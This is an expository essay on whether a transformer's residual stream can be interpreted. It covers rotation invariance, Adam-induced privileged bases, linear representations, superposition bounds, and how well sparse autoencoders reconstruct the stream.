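# Can the residual stream of a transformer be read, and would a different architecture make it easier?

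## What the residual stream is and what it means for it to be unconstrained

The residual stream is the running record that a transformer keeps for each piece of text it processes. Transformers are the standard type of neural network for building large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). The record is a list of numbers, several thousand in a modern model. Each layer of the network computes something from the list and adds its result back in, and the final list determines which word the model predicts next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), introduced the name and described the stream as a communication channel, which carries what the layers compute but computes nothing itself.

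Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who want to know how a model reaches its answers, therefore spend much of their effort on the stream. Nothing in the usual way of training a model keeps the stream tidy. Does that freedom make it hard to describe the model's computation in stable parts that a person can inspect? If it does, would a model built differently be easier to read, and how much extra training compute would it need or how much accuracy would it lose? Even if the stream is hard to read, every redesign might need too much compute or lose too much accuracy. The stream might also be readable enough already that nobody needs a redesign.

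### From text to prediction

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. A table called the embedding has a row of *d* numbers, or vector, for each entry. Each token's row becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Elhage and colleagues put *d*, the width of the model, at hundreds in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. All the layers then work on these vectors, one per position. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers.

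A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the stream vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a short "query", "key" and "value" for that position. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (softmax), and averages the values with those weights. A fourth matrix maps the average back to width *d*, and the head adds the result to the stream. Programmers usually write the heads of a layer as a single large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head alone and adding its output to the stream.

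The feed-forward block, or MLP, treats each position separately:

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here *h* is the stream vector, the *W*s are learned matrices, the *b*s are learned constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit between the two matrices is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and passes it through σ. The result, called its activation, scales one column of *W₂*. So a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream, and that multiple can be zero. Each head and each neuron adds its own term to the stream, as the blog post *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains, but the direction of a head's term changes with the input because it depends on the values the head has averaged. Many recent models use variants of this block. In a mixture-of-experts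 model, for example, a router picks a few small feed-forward blocks out of hundreds for each token.

Neurons are distinct from the coordinates of the stream, and there are many more of them. According to Elhage and colleagues, one feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A model of width 4,096 with 50 layers would have about 819,000 neurons, all reading from and writing to the same 4,096 coordinates. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture singles out individual neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The architecture does not single out the stream's coordinates in this way, so one could rotate them and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.

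Two operations remain. Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on the vector itself, which makes the step nonlinear, but for any one input it amounts roughly to multiplying by a number, and most analyses leave it out of their equations. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix *W_U*, which has one row per vocabulary entry. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this final step as

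$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where *h_L* is the stream after the last layer and LN the normalisation. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts every matrix a little to reduce the error.

### The stream as a running sum

Write *a_k* for what the attention heads of layer *k* add and *m_k* for what its feed-forward block adds. The update is then

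$$h_k = h_{k-1} + a_k + m_k$$

After one layer the stream holds *h₀ + a₁ + m₁*, with *h₀* the embedding, and after two it holds *h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂*. In general,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier components have written. In GPT-3, the final state is a sum of 193 vectors, many of which can be split further by head or by neuron. One of them is the embedding, which reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. On that path it can only help predict which tokens tend to follow the current one, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of "Obama" after "Barack".

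Components can pass results from one layer to the next only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. A late layer can directly read what an early one wrote, and Elhage and colleagues point out that you can calculate how strongly it does so by multiplying the early layer's writing matrix by the late layer's reading matrix. What a component writes stays in the stream until another component cancels it. The same researchers saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading something from the stream and writing back its negative.

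The residual stream is a sum, but that does not necessarily make it easy to read. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector *v* to the stream at layer 10. The stream at layer 30 does not simply become the old sum plus *v*, because every layer from 11 onward receives a different input and responds nonlinearly, so its output changes too. The note adds that even a network without a residual stream is a "sum" of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on all the others. That comparison seems a little unfair, since those zeros stop a late layer from reading an early one directly. But the note is still right that the sum is exact only for one run of the model on one input, and we can't rely on it to predict what will happen when somebody changes a term.

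Some recent transformers no longer use a plain sum. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attention Residuals* that adding every output with a fixed weight of one makes the vector grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. They instead use learned weights that depend on the input. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 uses this method, according to Kimi (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that carries several streams in parallel and mixes them at every layer through a matrix whose rows and columns each sum to one, which keeps training numerically stable. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists GLM-5.3-Flash as another model with such a design, with four streams. In all of these models, the residual stream can still be expanded into a weighted sum of outputs, but the weights change from input to input. Their designers aimed to improve training and performance,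 not legibility. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) has since adapted the usual interpretability tests, such as removing a component and watching the effect, to models with several streams.

### What training leaves free and what it fixes

The residual stream is unconstrained in the sense that standard training minimizes only the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss has no term for sparsity, so all 4,096 coordinates can be non-zero at every position. Apart from rounding, each coordinate can take any value, and no codebook limits the vector to a list of permitted states. No coordinates are reserved for grammar, facts or the model's plans. Any component can write in any direction, including directions that other components already use. Attention heads are mildly limited because each head's output passes through a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, but training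 determines where in the stream that space lies.

The residual stream is constrained in some ways. The designers choose its width before training starts. Each layer adds its update to the stream (or combines the two in a weighted sum, in the newer designs). The last vector must yield good predictions after one normalisation and one matrix multiplication. The embedding and unembedding each have a row for every token, which ties both ends of the stream to the vocabulary. The middle layers have no such tie, which is one reason why so much interpretability work concentrates there.

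An unconstrained residual stream can still have structure that its design doesn't require. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings of wide models mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest for other layers. They also expected the stream to be crowded. By their count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions could already have written to it, and the same number can read from it in later layers. They called activations like these "bottleneck activations" and expected them to be unusually hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to "architectural permissiveness", which lets training pack more features into a space than the space has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. If they are right, a different architecture could prevent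 this difficulty, though they class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### How much a stream vector could hold

A stream vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, occupies 65,536 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, because 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to single it out. The vector thus has room for almost 4,000 times as much information as the token the model emits at that position. The model card for Kimi K3, a frontier model, lists a width of 7,168 and a vocabulary of 160,000, which gives 114,688 bits per vector at 16 bits per number and a little over 17 bits per token.

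The first figure in each pair is an upper limit, not an estimate of how much the model uses. The vector at any position is a fixed function of the tokens up to that point, so it cannot carry more information than they do. The tokens carry at most 17 bits at the first position, however wide the stream is, and they could not fill 65,536 bits until nearly 4,000 tokens into the text. Much of the numerical precision is probably unused too, since Moonshot trains K3 to run with 8-bit activations from the fine-tuning stage on, and K3 still performs near the frontier.

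The comparison does show that the residual stream has room for far more than the model's output reveals. Over a long text, the stream could hold intermediate results or guesses about what comes later that never appear in the next token. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether it does, or in what form.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Neurons are the obvious units to try first when inspecting the stream, but many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts each produce a large activation in it and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. The second condition matters because a neuron might respond to something without any later effect.

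Researchers look for "features" instead, but the word is ambiguous. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. A representational feature is a direction returned by an analysis tool, typically a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites the stream as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A computational feature is an active component that the model's later computation depends on for a given task and input. A conceptual feature is a property of the data, such as whether a word is a noun.

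Suppose a tool finds a direction in the stream that is large on French text and small elsewhere. "This text is French" is a conceptual feature, and the direction is a representational feature that tracks it well. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction. To find out, the experimenter has to remove it and see whether the output changes. The output may stay the same if later layers get the same information from somewhere else. Mack and colleagues observe that tools applied after training use representational features as a stand-in for conceptual ones, while the usual tests check either the match with the data or the effect on the model. The stream can therefore be "readable" by one of these tests and not by the other.

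Barez and colleagues build two of the senses into their definition, which requires a feature to predict the presence of a concept and to have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Even a feature that meets both conditions may not be the model's full representation of the concept. Researchers have found a single direction in the stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only or the complete way the model represents refusal.

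A circuit is a small set of connected components that suffices to produce a given behaviour. The best-known example needs two attention heads in different layers. At each position, the earlier head writes into the stream which token came just before. The later head uses that record to find where the current token appeared earlier in the text, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. The nodes of this circuit are heads, which are parts of the network itself, so they certainly exist in the model. The nodes of other circuits are features, usually directions found by an analysis tool. Such a circuit describes the model's own computation only if those directions are also computational features.

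## What mathematical argument says about reading the stream

The transformer's equations give no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to correspond to features. Someone looking for features might start with the coordinates because there are only a few thousand of them and software stores each one separately.

### The rotation argument

Take a trained transformer and pick any rotation *R* of its *d*-dimensional stream, meaning a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. First replace each embedding row *e* with *Re*. Then multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by *R*, so that a component which used to add *a* now adds *Ra*. Because *Rh + Ra = R(h + a)*, the new stream is a rotated copy of the old one at every layer. Last, multiply every matrix *W* that reads the stream, including the unembedding, by the reverse rotation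 *Rᵀ*. Each reading component now computes

$$(W R^\top)(R h) = W h$$

and gets exactly the numbers it got before. The queries, keys, values, neuron activations and predictions all stay the same, while every coordinate of the stream changes.

Suppose coordinate 17 alone recorded whether the text is French in the original model. In the rotated model, that record is spread over all 4,096 coordinates, typically with about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its size in each. The two models behave identically, so if coordinate 17 means something in a real model, training must be the cause.

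In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) made this edit to a 200-million-parameter model with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike. Random rotations raised the model's test loss, which was about 3.02, by much less than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.

*ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. The rotation therefore doesn't change the angle between the direction one layer writes and the direction another layer reads. The argument shows that single coordinates have no guaranteed meaning, but directions and the angles between them are as real as before.

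Normalisation complicates this a little. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square value, which depends only on the vector's length, so a rotation doesn't affect it. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and the older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if you leave these steps as they are, the only changes of axes that preserve the model's behaviour are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Under RMSNorm any coordinate can flip separately, but under LayerNorm all must flip together.

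This restriction mostly comes from how the weights are written. Multiplying by the gains and then by a matrix is the same as multiplying by one adjusted matrix, so you can fold the gains into the weights, and Sweeney notes that the full freedom to rotate then returns. LayerNorm's subtraction removes the direction along which all coordinates are equal, but any rotation that leaves that direction alone still works. Even without this step, coordinate numbers have no fixed meaning, because coordinate 17 in one copy of a model can be minus coordinate 203 in another copy that behaves identically. In practice, models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep their coordinates in place. Between models from separate pretraining runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Sweeney could reliably match only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates.

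Neurons are different, because the function σ acts on each one separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and σ is ReLU, their activations are (1, 0), and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, you can't rotate a layer's neurons and compensate by changing the neighbouring matrices. It therefore makes sense to ask what a neuron responds to, in a way that it doesn't for a stream coordinate, though the answer may not be tidy.

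### Trained models do favour some coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is odd if the axes are arbitrary, since a large feature pointing in a random direction would spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues later saw the same thing in their 2023 study of a model 1,280 coordinates wide, where 20 to 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer.

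The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Kurtosis is high when a distribution has unusually many extreme values, and it equals 3 for a bell curve. If features point in random directions, the 1,280 numbers in a stream vector should look like draws from a bell curve. In the trained model, their kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same vectors lowered it to almost exactly 3, as expected if the extreme values line up with the original axes.

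They then ruled out two explanations, LayerNorm and floating-point precision. When they trained a model whose normalization had a single gain and didn't subtract the average, the extreme values were as prominent as before, perhaps more so. Precision could matter because computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might do better to keep its large features in their own coordinates. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation for all the layers, and the other used a separate rotation for every read and every write. Both performed as well as the ordinary model and had a stream kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The extreme values were still there in the axes the layers computed in when the rotation was shared, but nearly vanished when the rotations were independent. The transformer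 evidently doesn't need its features to align with the axes, and the alignment seems to build up when many layers train in the same axes.

That left Adam, the usual optimiser, as the most likely cause. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so training a rotated model gives the rotated version of the same result. Adam instead scales each weight's step using a running average of that weight's squared gradient. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains that squaring the gradient's entries and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Singh started pairs of transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Each pair stayed together under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their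 query and key matrices differed by 56%. Those rotations act in the heads' smaller spaces rather than in the stream, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not explain the stream's extreme values.

Caples and Neuhaus ran a more direct test in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout with gradient descent, although the gradient descent run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive, and for a small model on simple text it nearly is, though they leave open how exactly Adam pulls features towards the axes. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025)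 provides some support at a larger scale. It describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens, with near-zero excess kurtosis. Its developers used Muon, an optimiser that Singh's analysis groups with gradient descent, but they also changed the normalisation and the embedding, so the result can't be attributed to Muon alone.

The rotation argument is therefore correct about the architecture, but its prediction fails for models trained with Adam. The kurtosis results show that a few dozen coordinates are unusual in size, but not that those coordinates, let alone the other 1,200, stand for recognisable things.

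### Directions instead of coordinates

If coordinates have no guaranteed meaning, directions might. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the stream vector for an input *x* is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per feature:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here *a_i* is the direction for feature *i*, *z_i(x)* measures how strongly that feature is present, and *M* is the number of features. The features can be complicated functions of the text, since only the last step, from features to the vector, has to be linear.

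*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, linear representation, is the equation above. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has a probe, a direction *b_i* whose inner product with the stream vector is close to *z_i*. The probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of all the other features, but it need not point the same way as its own feature. So the best direction for detecting French may differ from the direction you would add to the stream to make the model write French.

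*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why a network would store features as directions. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. A feature stored in some curved form would take extra layers to extract.

The evidence that models represent features as linear directions is mixed, and it comes from studies of individual features, so finding a direction for gender tells you little about whether irony has one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where linear probes of the residual stream recover the state of the board. It also lists exceptions. Transformers represent the days of the week on a circle, and some recurrent networks encode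 a token's position in concentric layers, where distance from the centre matters rather than direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are clean linear directions, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that many features are close enough to linear for linear tools to be useful.

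*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream being a sum does not support the hypothesis, because it doesn't show that linear tools suit the stream. The sum holds only for a single run, since later layers respond nonlinearly to any change. Each feed-forward block begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, but a function that starts with a linear step can still do almost anything afterwards. The paper applies this to the logit lens, a tool that multiplies a middle layer's vector by the unembedding to see which words it favours. The architecture justifies that multiplication only at the last layer. Reading a middle layer the same way assumes that the remaining layers act linearly, and they don't. The paper doesn't dispute the hypothesis itself and accepts that such tools work to some extent, perhaps because residual connections make additive solutions easier to learn.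 It recommends that researchers defend each tool by its results.

This seems right, and it is compatible with the argument from *Toy Models*, because the note concerns what happens to a change after twenty more layers, while *Toy Models* concerns what a single neuron can pick out in one step. A direction can be easy for the next layer to read even when the effect of changing the stream along it is hard to predict.

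### More features than dimensions

A stream of width *d* can have at most *d* perpendicular directions. If a model used no more features than that, an analyst would only need to find the right rotation. Reading the stream is harder under superposition, where a model represents more features than the stream has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how a network can arrive at this.

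The set-up is small. Each input is a list of *M* made-up features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix to squeeze it into *d* dimensions, with *d* smaller than *M*, and then tries to rebuild the list using the same matrix turned around, a constant for each feature, and a ReLU at the end:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

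Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, counting some features more than others in the loss. Without a ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With a ReLU, it did the same when features were always active. As features became rarer, it began to store more than five, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in more crowded arrangements. In two dimensions, the network arranges five equally important, rare features as a regular pentagon.

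Rare features are seldom active together, and two features that share a direction interfere only when both are active. The ReLU also reduces interference. If French and sarcasm point in opposite directions, French text gives a negative reading for sarcasm, which the ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative constant *b* removes small positive errors too.

A simple case of the trade-off has two equally important features and one dimension, with each feature active with probability *p*. The network can keep one feature and always guess the average for the other, which gives a mean squared error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or it can store one as positive numbers and the other as negative ones, which gives an error of *p*²/3, because errors arise only when both are active. The second error is lower whenever *p* is below 4/7, and about a hundred times lower at *p* = 0.01. The best arrangement switches directly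 from one to the other at the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and found it both in calculated losses and in trained networks when they varied the features' rarity and importance.

"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that its geometry of pentagons and tetrahedra may be "too elegant to be true" outside the toy network, and describes what carries over to real networks as "very unclear". The toy network is also given a known set of independent features. Nobody knows the true list of features in a language model, and many of them surely occur together.

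### What interference costs

Crowding features together causes much less interference in high dimensions than in two. Two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for a width of 4,096. An active feature of strength 1 therefore shifts a probe's reading of an unrelated feature up or down by about 0.016. When *k* features are active, these errors partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of *k*. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the interference as about √(k/d). With 50 active features that is √(50/4096), or 0.11, against a true signal of 1.

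Interference that is harmless for one probe can cause false alarms when many probes are read at once. Suppose the stream stores a million features, equally strong and in random directions, and 50 are active at a time, which gives an interference of about 0.11. If the interference follows a bell curve and any reading above 0.5 counts as "present", about three of the million probes will give a false alarm on each token. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 reduces this to about one false alarm every 35 tokens, with hardly any misses. But if 200 features are active, the interference doubles to 0.22, and the same cut-off produces more than 3,000 false alarms per token. How well linear probes can read a crowded stream therefore depends heavily on how many features are active at once, and nobody has measured that number independently of the tools used to find the features.

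The cancellation also depends on luck. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, the false reading would be 50/64, or 0.78, nearly as strong as a real feature. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must grow roughly with *k*² if linear probes are to work for *every* possible set of *k* active features. Nonlinear decoding needs only about *k* log(*M/k*) dimensions. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that linear probes need only about *k* log *M* dimensions to work on typical inputs. For 50 features out of a million, ignoring constants, that is about 700 dimensions for typical inputs and about 35,000 for a guarantee. A stream of width 4,096 falls between the two. Linear probes on it could be accurate nearly always and still fail on some unusual combination of features, even though a nonlinear decoder could have recovered the information.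 Such failures matter when inspecting a model for rare and dangerous behaviour.

### Computing with crowded features

The network must also compute with what it stores. Theorists usually study this through a simple task, computing the AND of pairs of yes-or-no features (such as "is this French *and* is it a question?").

A single neuron can compute the AND of two binary features, since ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Doing this for all pairs of a thousand features would take about half a million neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that needs far fewer. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that the neuron fires when at least two of them are active. The AND of features 3 and 8 can then be read by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If few features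 are active at once, most of those neurons fire only when 3 and 8 are both on, and the occasional wrong firings average out. For *M* features, the number of neurons grows as *M*^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, rather than *M*², even when the input features are in superposition.

Networks may do something like this without much training, since the same researchers proved that a linear probe can extract all the pairwise ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. They also built networks of width *d* that imitate sparse logical circuits of width about *d*^1.5, using extra layers to correct errors so that the circuits can be deep. For a network of width 4,096, the circuit could be roughly 260,000 wide, again up to logarithmic factors.

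Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features of this kind. The core of the proof is a counting argument. A layer's weights have to specify which pairs the layer combines, and the number of possible choices is enormous. Two *n*-by-*n* matrices hold on the order of *n*² numbers, so if each number carries a fixed amount of information, the weights can distinguish only a limited number of choices. For 4,096 neurons, the limit is about 1.4 million features, ignoring constants. Adler and Shavit also give an explicit construction that nearly reaches the bound, and Adler and others later found one of its techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

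The ceiling applies to computing features, while storing them takes exponentially fewer resources. A stream might therefore hold a huge number of distinguishable directions, but each layer can create only a limited number of new ones, and that limit grows with the number of weights. So a complete inventory of features seems more feasible than the storage results alone would suggest, though it would still be long, at a million or more entries per layer.

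A more legible network, with a separate neuron for each of 1.4 million ANDs, would be hundreds of times wider than one with 4,096 neurons. It would not necessarily need many more weights, because only two inputs matter to each of those neurons. On this account, it would be inefficient to run mainly because it would be very wide and sparse, while the hardware is built for dense matrices.

Li and colleagues ask how wide a stored vector must be for one layer of threshold units to read off the AND of every pair of features correctly. For a million features with 50 active, the most lenient of their formulas gives a width of about 9,300. That formula is exact only as the numbers grow without limit, and no model needs all half a trillion pairs, but it suggests that a stream of width 4,096 could not make the AND of every pair of a million features available to the next layer at once.

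All these results assume that features are yes-or-no and that few are active at a time, and their bounds hold only up to constants or in the limit of very large networks. Hänni and colleagues list the yes-or-no features and the asymptotic bounds among the limitations of their work.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for a neuron that responds to unrelated things, so finding such a neuron doesn't establish that the model is in superposition.

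Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model uses two features, French and sarcasm. Training doesn't necessarily give each feature its own neuron. If the model stores them in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features and look polysemantic, but one rotation separates the features completely. In superposition, no rotation can separate all the features, because there are more features than dimensions.

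Features that aren't directions produce the same symptom. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a neuron that reads one axis of the plane will respond strongly to two or three neighbouring days and weakly to others, and a list of the inputs that activate it most may look arbitrary. A model that has memorised a long table might instead store each entry's number in binary. The neuron holding the third binary digit would then fire on half the entries, which would have no common theme, and there would be no small set of features to find. Trained networks probably don't do this on a large scale, but it is mathematically possible.

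The right untangling method depends on why the stream is tangled. A method that assumes few features and looks for a rotation will fail on superposition. One that assumes sparse linear features will return a list of directions even for the binary table, which doesn't fit that assumption.

Such a list would deserve trust under certain conditions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a well-behaved dictionary, with at most *K* active at once, and that the inputs cover enough combinations of them. Under these assumptions, any dictionary that is efficient in both its size and the number of entries it uses is either the original dictionary or needs at least 2*K* entries for some input. There is then a right answer, and an analyst can recognise it.

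No theorem can show that a trained language model meets the conditions. The proofs establish that networks *can* store far more features than they have dimensions and compute with them efficiently, and in toy models, training finds such solutions when the data have the right form. Whether GPT-3 or Kimi K3 has a dictionary of this kind depends on its weights and the text it learned from, and the only way to find out is to fit dictionaries to its activations and test the results.

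## Decompositions fitted to trained models

To fit a dictionary to a model, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record its stream vectors at one layer, and search for a list of directions that can rebuild each vector from only a few of them. They usually do this by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the recorded vectors, which leaves the language model unchanged.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

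The encoder turns a stream vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, one for each dictionary entry:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The decoder then adds the entries up, each scaled by its number:

$$\hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Here *d_i* is entry *i*'s fixed direction and *z_i* is its activation. Training adjusts the directions, *W_enc* and the *b*s to make the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* small. Each entry has a direction for detecting (its row of *W_enc*) and a direction for writing (*d_i*). These can differ, as a feature's probe can differ from the feature's direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) follows the usual practice of treating *d_i* as the feature.

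The dictionary has many more entries than the stream has dimensions. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 entries for a stream of width 2,304. An autoencoder that large could simply copy its input, so something has to keep nearly all the activations at zero.

The traditional method is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the activations to the loss:

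$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A larger λ gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction. The penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it also shrinks the activations of entries that should be on.

TopK drops the penalty and sets all but the *K* largest activations to zero, with *K* often 64. Every token then gets the same number of entries, whether it is a comma or a surname. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token over a batch, so individual tokens can have more or fewer.

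JumpReLU gives each entry its own learned threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The threshold works like the cut-off in the earlier false-alarm calculation. The loss penalizes the number of active entries, regardless of their size.

Fitting a dictionary takes little compute by the standards of language models. Korznikov and colleagues fitted each of theirs in about 12 hours on one GPU, using 500 million tokens of text.

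### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out. Its recent popularity dates from 2023, when researchers at Anthropic applied it to the neurons of a one-layer transformer and found entries for features such as DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Anthropic fitted dictionaries of up to 34 million entries to the middle of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The same year OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that larger dictionaries generally did better on its measures of quality. Several groups have since released dictionaries for open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has tested how useful the entries are.

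Entries start out unnamed, so researchers give a language model passages on which an entry is active and have it write a short description. To score the description, they show a model new passages with some tokens marked, and it uses the description to judge whether those are the tokens on which the entry is active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Other tests look at the whole dictionary. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the stream that the reconstruction captures. In sparse probing, the experimenter checks whether a handful of entries is enough to classify text, for instance by sentiment. In steering, the experimenter sets one activation to a chosen value α and adds back whatever the reconstruction missed. The rest of the dictionary cancels out, which leaves

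$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

So steering with an entry amounts to adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream.

### What the reconstruction loses

The most direct test of a dictionary is to feed *ĥ* to the later layers in place of *h* and measure how much the loss rises. Papers often report the result as "loss recovered", where 0% is the loss after setting the stream to zero and 100% is the original loss. This scale makes dictionaries look better than they are. If a model has a loss of 2 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12, a dictionary that gives a loss of 2.5 recovers 95%, although a model with a loss of 2.5 is much worse than one with a loss of 2.

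Training compute is a better unit, because it shows how much training a model would need to reach the same loss. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, estimated in 2024 that a model with an autoencoder inserted at a single layer typically performs like one trained with 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports a result at the top of that range: running GPT-4 through a 16-million-entry autoencoder gave the performance of a model trained with roughly 10 times less compute. That may still be the only such figure for an autoencoder. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues looked for others to compare with their own method and found none.

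The errors also do more harm than their size suggests. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* finds that replacing the true vector with its reconstruction changes the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance. The cause is unclear, but an autoencoder's error may fall more on the directions that later layers read, whereas a random error spreads over all the stream's dimensions, most of which those layers probably ignore.

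Explained variance can hide the problem. In many models, some coordinates of the residual stream take such extreme values that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, which was only about 0.11% of the total. Across the models tested, dictionaries with 64 active entries left 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

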